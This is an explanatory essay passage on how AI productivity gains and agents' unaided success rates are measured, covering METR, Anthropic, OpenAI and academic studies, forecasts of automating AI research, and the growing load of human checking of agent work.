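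Some of the judge's errors came from the limited information it had. It tended to count a task as successful if the user quit without complaining. It processed each transcript separately, so it could count two sessions even when one undid the other's work. It also based its time estimates on a general engineer, while METR's staff mostly do work they specialise in and would have finished sooner.

METR also asked several staff members, at the end of the day or the next morning, how much faster Claude Code had made their work. Every answer was lower than the estimate from that person's transcripts. Developers in METR's first trial had overestimated how much AI helped them, so there is reason to doubt a method that produces even higher figures than people's own impressions.

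The time spent with AI is uncertain too. The count leaves out the half hour a programmer spends reading an agent's code without typing, and the time a colleague spends reviewing the change later. The factor can therefore omit much of the time people spend checking the work. The count can also be too high, because someone who types one line and then leaves is counted as working for a full ten minutes.

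Even a correct factor would not show how much more useful work a person gets done. METR looked at eight pull requests by one staff member, who would not have done three and a half of them without AI. Those made up about 47% of the time that all eight were estimated to take without AI. If the same share applied to the shop's programmer, only about 3.2 of the six hours of work would have been done without AI. Counting the rest as worthless would cut the factor from 4 to 2.1. The extra work is presumably worth something, so the right figure lies in between.

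The transcripts also leave out the rest of the working day. METR gives the example of a researcher who spends four hours in meetings and four hours working with Claude Code, which speeds up that work by a factor of 4. The researcher then does 20 hours' worth of work in an eight-hour day, a gain of 2.5 times. This calculation follows Gustafson's law and assumes that the researcher has a use for 16 hours' worth of code. If the researcher needs only the code that used to take four hours, the day's work takes five hours instead of eight, a speedup of 1.6 by Amdahl's law.

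Transcripts can still capture parallel work, which METR's trials missed. The staff member with the highest factor ran an average of 2.3 main agents at once, while the others averaged between 1.05 and 1.5. METR's first trial had developers complete one task at a time, so it could not have measured a gain from running several agents. METR can't tell whether parallel work caused the higher factor, and the extra jobs may have been less valuable.

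### Millions of conversations

Anthropic's *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (2025) applies the same idea on a much larger scale. Claude estimated times for the tasks in 100,000 conversations from Anthropic's chat service. It estimated that the average task would take about 90 minutes without AI and that using Claude saved about 80% of the time.

The 18-minute figure is the weak point because a chat transcript doesn't record what people do with an answer after they close the window. If someone spends another 18 minutes checking and correcting it, the saving falls from 80% to 60%, and if the answer is useless, no time is saved. In November 2025, Anthropic classified 45% of conversations as handing Claude the task and 52% as working on it together, so most conversations provide little evidence of what Claude can do alone.

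The Decoder reports that Anthropic later cut its forecast of productivity gains roughly in half to account for failed tasks. The company had Claude judge the outcomes of tasks in a million chats and a million transcripts from other software that uses Claude, all from November 2025. Complex tasks offered larger time savings but also failed more often, so an average saving that assumes success is most misleading for the long tasks that seem to benefit most.

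AI models are better at classifying what happened in a transcript than at estimating what would have happened without AI. In a study of Claude Code, Anthropic checked a model's labels against automatic logs and found that more than 90% of the sessions labelled as creating or changing code did contain code changes. Logs can't confirm a model's estimate of how long a task would have taken by hand, because nobody did it that way.

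Estimates based on finished code instead of transcripts have the same problem. Epoch AI had no transcripts, so it adapted METR's method to pull requests from the public code of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. It notes that some of the code would have taken too much work to write by hand in exactly that form, so comparing the actual time with the estimated time without AI overstates the gain. Epoch AI also had to assume that developers spread their hours evenly over the days they worked on a change.

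### A company that doubled its code changes

Counting finished work avoids guessing how long each task would have taken without AI. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) followed 802 developers at one software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The company paid for unlimited use of AI coding tools.

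The company reached the goal in the tenth month. The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. By then the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as written by AI. The label doesn't record how much the developer directed the work, so the 90% is not an unaided success rate.

Other changes across the company could also have raised output. Because developers had started using AI at different times, He and colleagues could estimate its effect separately. They compared each developer's output before and after starting, then subtracted the change over the same months among colleagues whose use of AI had not changed. Economists call this method difference-in-differences. For example, if a developer's output rises by 40% after starting to use AI, while output rises by 10% among colleagues who don't use it, the estimated effect of AI is roughly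 30%.

By this method, output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI and kept growing as the developer used it more, reaching about 1.46 times the original level by April 2026. The rest of the doubling happened for everyone at about the same time. AI could have caused it, for instance through better models or AI code review, but so could something unrelated. He and colleagues therefore estimate that AI multiplied output by between about 1.5 and 2.09. If working hours and the size of each change had stayed the same, developers would have spent between 32% and 52% less time on each change.

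Even the lower figure is uncertain. Two stricter versions of the calculation compare each developer only with people who have not yet started using AI. They give gains of about 14% and 18%, neither clearly different from zero. He and colleagues think these versions understate a gain that grows with use. The heaviest users roughly tripled their output while the lightest gained nothing, but this may be because productive developers use AI more.

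Developers have a reason to split their work into smaller pull requests when a company announces that it will count them, but He and colleagues found little sign of this. The median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, and new features grew faster than pull requests as a whole. Developers also worked slightly more days, but that explains at most a fifth of the increase.

The gain was much larger in newer code. Starting to use AI raised output by about 44% in projects the company had created since 2022. The estimate for older projects was 12%, and the true effect could be zero. METR's first trial, in which AI slowed developers down, also took place in old and complicated projects.

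### Whether the extra changes were good

The share of pull requests that reverted an earlier change did not rise. In the two weeks after an AI-written change, its author was also no more likely to follow it with a bug fix than with a new feature. This is reasonable evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but a revert happens only if somebody notices a fault and undoes the change instead of repairing it. If the shop's new billing code charges some customers a few cents too much, months may pass before anybody reverts it.

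Bug fixes grew to 2.6 times their earlier level at the usage reached in April 2026, compared with 1.8 times for all pull requests. The developers may have been fixing old faults they had never had time for, or repairing new ones that AI had introduced. He and colleagues couldn't tell which, because they had no data from the company's list of reported faults.

The number of pull requests also leaves out the added spending and review work. Monthly spending on Claude Code rose from $42 per developer in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026. Spending per pull request rose more than tenfold, and the load on each human reviewer doubled. The company is also an unusually favourable case, with unlimited AI budgets, many new projects and strong pressure to use the tools. The researchers advise reading their result as an upper bound on what a typical company could expect.

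### Why releases rose less than code

A pull request doesn't benefit the shop's customers until the shop releases the new code. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, measured several stages between the first line of code and the release. They combined public activity on the code-hosting site GitHub with Microsoft's records of who used which AI tools, covering more than 100,000 developers between 2022 and 2026.

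The study compared each developer who adopted a tool with a similarly active developer in the same week one year earlier. Comparing them with other developers in the same week would have been less reliable, because many people who appeared not to use AI were probably using it privately. The tools were autocomplete (which suggests code as the developer types), agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work on a task alone. The table shows the combined effect of adopting all of them.

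| Measure | Activity after adoption, relative to before |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of related changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Autocomplete alone raised commits by about 40%. Adding agents that work alongside the developer brought the increase to 140%, and adding agents that work alone brought it to 180%, but releases rose by only 30%.

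Demirer and colleagues explain the gap with a version of the O-ring argument. People still have to review the code, decide what belongs in the product, and prepare the release. Extra code can't easily replace that work. The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input can replace another, and it is zero if the two are useful only in fixed proportions. Demirer and colleagues estimate it at 0.25, which is low.

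A simple version of their model shows what this means. Let C be the amount of code and H the amount of human work needed to turn it into a release, both relative to their starting levels. If the two matter equally, an elasticity of 0.25 gives

output = (½ × C^(−3) + ½ × H^(−3))^(−1/3)

With no extra human work, H stays at 1, and doubling the code raises output by 21%. Unlimited code raises it by only 26%, because human work is then the only limit. The full model has several stages, and the gain shrinks at each one. In an MIT Sloan article, Demirer advises companies to look for where people spend too much time and see whether AI can help there.

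Bottlenecks may not explain the whole gap. Developers may put more into each release, which a count of releases would miss. AI may also write longer code for the same result, so a seventeenfold increase in lines surely overstates how much more work developers did. The data come mostly from public projects and leave out software that companies build for their own use. Demirer and colleagues could judge quality only indirectly, by how much people used the finished products.

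The number of new apps has grown since mid-2025 in three of the four app marketplaces studied, sharply in Apple's App Store and the Chrome Web Store. But total use of new apps in their first three months did not grow in any of the four, and a larger share of new apps failed to find even a modest audience. Either many of the additional apps are poor, or people need more time to discover them.

The company in the study by He and colleagues counted pull requests, which come in the middle of this chain. Among the GitHub developers, pull requests rose by 150% but releases rose by only 30%. So the company's customers may have received far less than double the new software, though the company's developers and the GitHub developers are too different to estimate how much less.

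### Unaided success on OpenAI's research tasks

Pull requests and releases show what people and agents produce together. OpenAI has also estimated how often agents complete tasks for its researchers without human intervention. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the figures from the company's November report.

| Estimated human time for the task | March 2026 | October 2026 |
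|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success varied greatly by type of work. Between 1 August and 18 October, agents succeeded unaided on 79% of tasks that involved watching training runs for problems, but on 25% of tasks that involved writing inference and serving code, which runs finished models and delivers their answers to users.

Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, describes the second result as agents failing 75% of the coding tasks. This overstates the failures, because the 75% includes tasks that an agent finished after a researcher stepped in. In its September report, OpenAI found that over half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours had involved at least one intervention, so the overall success rate for these tasks, with or without help, was more than twice the unaided rate.

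The unaided success rate can be enough on its own to save time. Suppose a researcher has a three-hour task that takes five minutes to explain and 20 minutes to check. If the agent has a 46% chance of success and the researcher redoes the whole task by hand when it fails, the expected time is 5 + 20 + 0.54 × 180, or about 122 minutes. Even though the agent fails more often than it succeeds, the researcher saves about a third of the time.

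### How OpenAI judged success

OpenAI could not grade every task by hand, so an AI agent classified the outcomes for the September report. The report included only tasks whose outcomes OpenAI could establish from evidence. The November comparison used an updated method, so the figures in the two reports may not be comparable.

Leaving out uncertain cases can greatly affect the reported success rate. Suppose researchers delegate 100 tasks to agents, 30 have unclear outcomes, and the agents succeed on half of the other 70. The reported rate is 50%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 35% to 65%. Outcomes may be unclear more often when a researcher loses interest in a result or quietly redoes the work, and the reported rate would then be too high.

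Interventions are also hard to interpret. A researcher who interrupts an agent out of impatience turns a possible unaided success into an assisted one. A researcher who misses an error may record a failure as a success. Neither problem arises in a benchmark where a fixed program scores the work and nobody watches the agent.

OpenAI also warned that researchers may have changed what they delegated between March and October. Such a change could raise the average success rate even if the agents never improved. Suppose researchers delegate only monitoring tasks, 79% of which succeed, and serving-code tasks, 25% of which succeed. If monitoring grows from 10% of the tasks to 40%, the average success rate rises from 30% to 47%.

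Changes in the mix of tasks may have affected the success rate. Between January and August, OpenAI saw notable growth in the use of agents for monitoring training runs and for technical help. But it also found that researchers were delegating more high-level and longer tasks, which would lower the success rate. Comparing tasks that take humans a similar amount of time, as the table does, limits this second effect, but two three-hour tasks can still be very different in difficulty. Most of the increase probably reflects better agents, since a doubling in seven months fits the progress on benchmarks, but the records can't show how much.

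### Comparing the rates with time horizons

METR's curve can turn OpenAI's rates into rough time horizons. With each range represented by its midpoint on a logarithmic scale (about 2.8 and 5.7 hours), the October figures give a slope of 0.66, close to the average of about 0.6 in METR's original data. They give a 50% horizon of about two hours and 15 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 16 minutes, the same as Naam's estimate for OpenAI. The March figures give a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes, so the 50% horizon doubled about every five months.

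These horizons are calculated from two points per month, and OpenAI estimated the human times instead of measuring them. Still, the October horizon is far shorter than the working week that the best models reach on METR's new tasks, and people disagree about what this means for forecasts.

Naam's 80% horizon for Google was only nine minutes. The two companies' employees may delegate different work, so Google's agents aren't necessarily worse.

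According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks that take researchers* (2026), Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August by the company's internal measure, up from under 1% in February. Leading a task means completing most of it from a broad instruction under human supervision. The 26% is a share of all the company's research work, weighted by human working time, while OpenAI's 46% is a success rate on tasks that researchers chose to delegate. A company whose staff delegated only a few easy tasks could have a high success rate and a low share. Anthropic's figure also relies partly on Claude's own ratings. Neither figure measures how much faster research is going, which METR has assessed separately at Anthropic.

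### What only records show

Real tasks depend on unwritten knowledge, unfinished code and the habits of a particular team, most of which benchmark designers have to remove. The 25% success rate on serving code is useful because it comes from real tasks, even if nobody outside OpenAI can see them. A benchmark average would not show a manager that success rates for two jobs in the same research group differ by 54 percentage points.

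Records can also cover the same people for years. At the company He and colleagues studied, a trial of a few weeks might have found only the initial 12% and missed the growth that came with longer use. Demirer and colleagues could track code through to its release and the app store, while timing in most trials ends when the task is done.

Trials are unlikely to measure some of the benefits of AI agents. OpenAI found that its researchers were posting fewer requests for technical help in one of the main internal channels. Several teams that held regular sessions to help with failed experiments saw attendance fall during 2026, and one team stopped holding them. The colleagues who used to answer questions save time, but the time recorded for the researcher's own task doesn't include that saving.

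Other records measure activity, which is easy to mistake for results. In October, agents at OpenAI ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day. That total counts time spent on a mistaken idea the same as time spent solving the problem. The Rundown AI points out that running time is a poor guide to the quality of the work, and researchers whom OpenAI interviewed complained about "AI slop" and agents' poor research judgement.

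OpenAI also asked 101 people what they would give up to keep their agents. The median respondent said they would trade 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access, though the trade was hypothetical. People can value agents this highly even though the agents fail to finish more than half of two-to-four-hour tasks alone, because partly finished work also saves time.

### Self-selection and company reporting

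People mostly give agents work that they expect agents to do well. METR notes that a high success rate in transcripts therefore doesn't show how well agents would do the tasks people keep for themselves. Suppose the shop's programmers delegate 60 of their 100 monthly jobs and the agent completes 30, a success rate of 50%. If it would have completed only 4 of the other 40, its success rate on all 100 would be 34%.

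Company records leave out the work on which people expect AI to help least, so they probably overstate how much of the work an agent could finish alone. METR's second trial had the opposite problem, because it left out tasks that developers didn't want to do without AI.

Self-selection also affects comparisons over time. As people learn what agents are good at and choose tasks accordingly, the success rate can rise even if the agents haven't changed. It can also stay flat while agents improve quickly, if people respond to each improvement by delegating harder tasks.

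Another problem is that companies report on themselves. OpenAI builds the agents, employs the people who use them, chose the method for judging success, and sells access to similar systems. It did publish some bad news, including the 25% alongside the 79% and its researchers' complaints, but outsiders can't examine the tasks or rerun the classifier on them. The data in He and colleagues' study are also private, though the company took no part in the analysis and the researchers have published their code.

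A company could remove most of the selection problem by giving agents a random sample of its tasks, including some that staff would normally keep. It would have to accept more failures during the test, and people who don't know which outputs to trust would have to check them all. For estimates of time saved, METR suggests comparing the time-saving factor estimated from transcripts with the result of a randomised trial. If the two differed by a consistent amount, researchers could correct the transcript estimate instead of repeating the more expensive trial.

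## What each measure predicts about handing work over to AI

Forecasters use both measures to predict when AI will take over whole jobs, most often those of the programmers and researchers who build AI. Some extend the trend in time horizons until it reaches a task length they take to mean full automation. Others start from research acceleration, which is how many times faster AI research progresses with AI's help.

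### Extending time horizons to full automation

The best-known forecasts come from the AI Futures Project, a research group that published the AI 2027 scenario in April 2025. They predicted when a "superhuman coder" would arrive. titotal's *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* describes this as an AI that does an AI researcher's job 30 times as fast and 30 times as cheaply as a person. One of the group's two methods extrapolated METR's time horizons to the length needed for that milestone. titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, found errors in the model. According to the AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, correcting them moved this method's median date from August 2027 to November 2029.

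The group's later AI Futures Model predicts when an AI company will have an "Automated Coder", meaning that the company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, at first thought this would require an 80% time horizon of three years of human work. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), he lowered the requirement to one year because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him, and shortened his estimate of the horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to four. His median date for the Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. Eli Lifland now assumed a doubling time of 4.5 months, and his median moved from early 2032 to mid-2030.

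The change in doubling time probably mattered more than the change in threshold. Opus 4.6 had an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes, which has to double 10.7 times to reach a working year of 2,000 hours. That takes 59 months at the old rate and 43 at the new one, a difference of 16 months. Keeping the three-year threshold would have added 1.6 doublings, or about six months at the new rate.

### How a stricter success rate moves the date

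If horizons at different success rates all grow at the same speed, asking for a higher success rate adds a fixed delay:

delay = doubling time × log₂(50% horizon ÷ horizon at the required rate)

Suppose the best models had a 50% horizon of 40 hours in November 2026, as Kinniment and colleagues' update suggests, and the 80% horizon was a fifth as long. On the same curve, the 99% horizon would be about 12 minutes. The table shows when each horizon would reach one working year, at the recent doubling time and at the longer one METR first reported.

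| Required success rate | Horizon in November 2026 | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40 hours | July 2028 | March 2030 |
| 80% | 8 hours | April 2029 | July 2031 |
| 99% | 12 minutes | November 2030 | August 2034 |

Requiring 80% reliability instead of 50% delays the dates by about eight months at the faster rate and 16 at the slower one. The last row is only an illustration, since nobody has measured a 99% horizon. ErnestScribbler considered a systematic error of a factor of 2.3 in the horizons, which would move the dates in the faster column by only about four months.

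The table also assumes a constant doubling time. If each doubling took 10% less time than the one before, the 80% horizon would reach a working year in about 20 months instead of 29, and would grow past any finite length within 36 months. If each doubling took 10% more time, reaching a working year would take 41 months. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) criticises the AI Futures Model for depending so heavily on this assumption, because changing it can move the predicted date of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. METR's simpler model has eight parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Model.

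### Cotra's forecast and very long tasks

Ajeya Cotra's January 2026 forecast shows how quickly an extrapolation can go out of date. Cotra forecast a 24-hour horizon by the end of the year, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40. By March, Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of the 19 software tasks in METR's suite that were estimated to take people more than eight hours, though it reliably solved only four. Cotra then guessed that the horizon would pass 100 hours by the end of the year. The horizon METR reported in November, one working week, is at the top of the January range and well below the March guess, although the new suite contains different tasks and the year is not over.

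Cotra also doubts that "time horizon" still means much for projects that take months. Debugging one failing test is hard to divide between people, but a team can split a year-long software project into pieces of a few weeks each. If agents could do this too, an agent that consistently completed 80-hour tasks might keep making progress on a project of any size, and full automation would need a horizon much shorter than a year. Cotra thinks this probably won't fully work, because dividing a six-month project cleanly enough might take two months.

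An employer who plans to delegate a project in pieces needs either very high reliability on each piece or a good way to catch failures between pieces. If a project has 50 week-long pieces and nobody repairs a failed one, an agent that completes 99% of such pieces finishes the whole project 61% of the time, and one that completes 80% almost never does.

### Forecasting automation from time saved

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project began to rely less on horizons. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, say it is unclear what time horizon an Automated Coder needs, or whether any finite one would be enough. They now prefer to extrapolate coding uplift, the speedup that AI gives to software engineers at the leading companies. An uplift of 1 means no effect, so they assume that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially:

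months remaining = doubling time × log₂((uplift needed − 1) ÷ (uplift now − 1))

Kokotajlo estimated a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and a required uplift of 20, which puts the required uplift 21 months away, in May 2028. He treats 1.04, from METR's second developer trial, as roughly a lower bound on present uplift, and starting from that figure moves the date to spring 2030. The estimate of 2 draws partly on a survey in which Anthropic's staff reported an average uplift of 4. Such self-reports can be wrong, since people in METR's first trial thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down.

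Lifland and colleagues got similar dates from horizons, uplift and company revenue, and call the agreement somewhat encouraging. But their overall medians ranged from November 2027 for Kokotajlo to January 2030 for Lifland. Lifland's 10th and 90th percentiles were June 2027 and October 2070. All these dates assume that companies go as fast as is technically feasible.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

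AI research needs computing power and good ideas as well as engineering, so a speedup for engineers doesn't show how much faster AI is improving. METR tried to measure the overall effect at Anthropic between 12 August and 29 October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR used the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff, held about 15 interviews, and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the analysis.

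METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times. The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give between 1.1 and 2.9.

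When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' abilities, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' are. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone who looked only at public models could see a single jump at Claude Mythos Preview and no lasting change in pace. The case for a lasting change depends on scores for unreleased Anthropic models.

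METR tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. It thinks other factors also contributed in late 2025. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR is confident that faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to train models, is not the explanation. If AI caused 80% of the increase from 1 to 1.9, the acceleration due to AI is about 1.7.

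Outsiders can't check that guess. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic told METR it wanted to remove information that could help other developers go faster. METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers who saw all of it might still disagree.

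nostalgebraist offers a rival explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a series of posts begun in 2024. OpenAI's progress on the Epoch index roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when the company introduced models trained to reason before answering. Anthropic's progress did not speed up until late 2025, when it did so by a similar amount. Nobody attributed OpenAI's speedup to coding agents, which were too weak at the time. Anthropic may therefore have gained from the same change in training a year later.

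This explanation fits the public scores well, including the lower figure for all developers. METR's answer, that AI now causes most of the acceleration, rests on evidence that Anthropic redacted. Scores over the next year should help decide between the two, because a single training improvement would leave progress faster but steady, while AI assistance should make it keep accelerating as the assistants improve.

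### Anthropic's own threshold

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing dangerous capabilities, includes a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains the threshold's two conditions. Anthropic must observe or expect progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research. It must also be plausible that the cause is AI automating research rather than faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

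Anthropic wrote in its filing to go public that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on the assessment or see the redacted parts, thinks Anthropic has already crossed it. Whether it has depends partly on how one reads the policy. Overall progress is close to twice the old rate, but the speedup that METR attributes to AI is closer to 1.7 times.

Anthropic had been close to the threshold of a twofold speedup for months. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company's public risk report in August described AI as speeding up research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below 2 and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's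 Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold. Because these estimates are so imprecise, a policy that depends on whether the speedup is above or below 2 leaves a lot to the company's judgement.

### Fast research with people still in charge

Cotra argues that researchers must have sped up far more than twofold for progress to double. A model's capability depends on training compute and on better methods. If the two used to contribute equally, and only the methods sped up, they would have to improve three times as fast to double the total. Finding better methods takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. Cotra uses a simple Cobb–Douglas formula, a standard way to combine inputs in economics, with equal weights:

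rate of improvement in methods = labour^½ × experiment compute^½

If compute stays the same, labour has to grow ninefold for methods to improve three times as fast. Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra gives a range of fourfold to ninefold. Researchers have also used up the easier ideas faster than before, so Cotra's rough estimate for today is tenfold, which happens to be close to the 12 that Anthropic's staff report informally.

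The estimate of ten depends heavily on the weights. If methods have to improve 2.5 times as fast, equal weights imply about six times as much labour, while a labour weight of 0.7 implies only 3.7 times as much. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* doubted even a fourfold gain in the spring. A fourfold gain here means that AI is as useful as making every employee four times faster at everything, including meetings and thinking.

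Even a tenfold speedup wouldn't mean that AI works alone. Suppose a task takes a researcher ten hours without AI. Briefing an agent and checking its work takes 30 minutes, and correcting a bad result takes another hour. If the agent fails half the time, the researcher spends an average of one hour per task, which is a tenfold speedup. But the agent's unaided success rate is 50%, and a person directs and checks every task.

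Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a similar arrangement, in which engineers direct and review while Claude writes the code. Each engineer contributed eight times as many lines per day in the second quarter of 2026 as before, though Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. METR (2026) calculated the effect on research if the extra lines were as good as the old ones. If coding used to take half of researchers' time, the same kind of formula gives 8^½, or about 2.8, times as much research from coding agents alone. By Anthropic's internal measure, Claude led only about a quarter of the company's research and development in August, so people still led most of the work while progress was well above its old rate.

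### What the acceleration implies for forecasts

The assessment changed several forecasts within days. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) had given AI less than a 4% chance of speeding up progress 1.7 times by November, even in their most aggressive model. They now expect a "Superhuman AI Researcher" in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down. At that point, a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI.

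Their methods give a range of dates. Filtering the AI Futures Model for simulations that match METR's estimate gives a median of February 2027. Extending the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation gives late 2027, and extending the uplift that staff report gives mid-2028. These dates support each other less than they seem to, because most of the methods draw on what Anthropic and its employees say about the company. Lifland and colleagues name METR's report as the biggest influence on their new forecast, so they would probably have to push their dates back if nostalgebraist's explanation is right.

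In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) updates strongly towards earlier dates for AI fully automating AI research. Davidson treats as a separate question whether progress would then keep accelerating until AI became superintelligent, often called an intelligence explosion. That requires every link in a loop to be strong: better AI has to supply more research labour, more labour has to produce more research, and more research has to produce better AI.

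Davidson thinks the first link is much stronger than it seemed, because about two years' worth of improvement in benchmark scores brought a large increase in labour. The evidence on the second link is weaker. The pace of progress doubled although training compute did not grow any faster, which counts against the view that extra labour barely helps without extra compute. But compute could still cap the speedup at several times today's pace. METR saw no sign of a major bottleneck in the next 12 months, though Anthropic redacted its analysis of several possible ones. Davidson concludes that an intelligence explosion may or may not happen. An earlier version of the essay says full automation would make progress two to three times faster even without an intelligence explosion.

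### Naam's challenge to the benchmarks

Ramez Naam argues that forecasts based on benchmarks greatly exaggerate what agents can do at work. He finds that extrapolations from METR's chart exceed the 80% horizons at OpenAI and Google by factors of 33 and 41, and that the original AI 2027 scenario exceeds them by factors of 111 and 114. He also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than either forecast predicts.

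The size of the gap depends heavily on which models are compared. Compared with the best model available anywhere on 1 September, whose extrapolated horizon was 26.7 hours, the ratios are 133 for OpenAI and 177 for Google. Comparing models of similar general ability removes about three quarters of that gap. If METR's November results, which give the best models an 80% horizon of four to eight hours, replace Naam's extrapolation, the gap for OpenAI is smaller but still large, at a factor of 15 to 30.

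Another objection is that some tasks employees give to agents are impossible, or so poorly specified that nobody could complete them. METR removes such tasks from its suite, but a company's records include them. If a fifth of the tasks are impossible, even a perfect agent succeeds on only 80%. Such tasks can have a large effect on OpenAI's October figures. The table shows METR's curve refitted to OpenAI's success rates after removing different shares of impossible tasks.

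| Share of tasks that are impossible | 50% horizon on the rest | 80% horizon on the rest | Gap from the extrapolated nine hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 hours 15 minutes | 16 minutes | 33 times |
| 20% | about 4 hours | 44 minutes | 12 times |
| 40% | about 7.5 hours | about 2.5 hours | 4 times |

Impossible tasks could explain the whole gap only if they made up more than half of the tasks, which is hard to believe. A smaller share would still explain much of the gap, but OpenAI's published rates don't show how large the share is.

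Impossible tasks could also explain the slow growth. By the same calculation, OpenAI's 80% horizon rose only from 13 minutes in March to 16 in October, a doubling time of about 19 months. If a fifth of the tasks were impossible in both months, it rose from 19 minutes to 44, doubling about every six months. The 80% horizon would take 20 years to reach a working year at the first pace and less than six at the second. I extrapolated both figures from two success rates per month, so neither is a forecast, but they show that Naam's argument about growth is much more fragile than the argument about the present gap.

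Staff may also delegate harder work as agents improve. That would make growth look slower than it is, but it can't explain why agents do so much worse on real tasks than on METR's. Missing context probably explains more of that difference, and a company can't ignore it when deciding whether to delegate.

Naam also responds to the objection that Anthropic may be far ahead of both companies. The critique uses little or no Anthropic data because the company has not published figures as detailed as OpenAI's, and Naam calls on it to do so. Until it does, outsiders cannot tell whether its agents' 80% horizon on real work is also just minutes long.

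If horizons on real work are shorter but growing just as fast, the gap matters less for long-range forecasts than it seems to. A horizon 33 times shorter needs five extra doublings, which take 18 months at METR's recent rate. If horizons on real work are also growing more slowly, the delay could be many years. Naam's figures don't contradict METR's assessment of Anthropic, because researchers can work much faster with agents even if the agents need frequent correction.

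### Which forecast each measure supports

Time saved is the better guide to how much each worker will produce over the next year or so, while people remain in charge of the work. In METR's survey, technical workers estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable in March 2026, and they expected 2.5 times by March 2027. These multiples are probably too high, but a manager planning next year's budget is right to ask how much value AI adds to people's work, and the answer doesn't depend on whether agents can finish anything alone.

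Forecasting when people can hand the work over entirely requires unaided success rates at the level the job demands, measured on the employer's own tasks rather than as a 50% horizon on METR's tasks. Research may be especially hard to forecast this way. Newsroom America notes that developers struggle to train models by trial and error on tasks where success takes a long time to confirm, such as choosing a new research direction.

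The AI Futures Project's uplift method uses time saved to predict full automation, so it must assume that checking AI's work will become much faster or unnecessary as uplift grows from 2 to 20. An uplift of 20 leaves a person three minutes for each hour of work that AI replaces. On the one-hour billing repair, the instructions and a ten-minute check limit the speedup to 4. Until agents are reliable enough to need so little checking, uplift could level off well before the forecast date.

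## What each measure implies for human oversight

Checking limits the speedup on each task, and the hours of checking add up across all the tasks a firm delegates. Suppose the online shop's agents do 100 tasks a day and succeed at 90% of them. A year later, its agents succeed at 98%, and because they are better and cheaper, the shop gives them 1,000 tasks a day. The failure rate has fallen from 10% to 2%, but the number of failures has risen from 10 to 20 a day.

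At ten minutes per task, checking every task used to take about 17 hours a day. It now takes 167 hours, which is full-time work for 21 people.

Measurements of time saved don't show this load. If each task takes an hour by hand and five minutes to explain to an agent, the agents save 92% of the production time in both years. Even if the shop includes the time spent checking the work and redoing every failure by hand, the saving per task rises from 65% to 73% while the total hours of checking grow tenfold. Something similar is already happening with code. The load on each reviewer doubled at the company that He and colleagues studied.

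The shop can check everything, a random sample, what the agent or a second model flags, or only actions that nobody can undo.

### Checking everything

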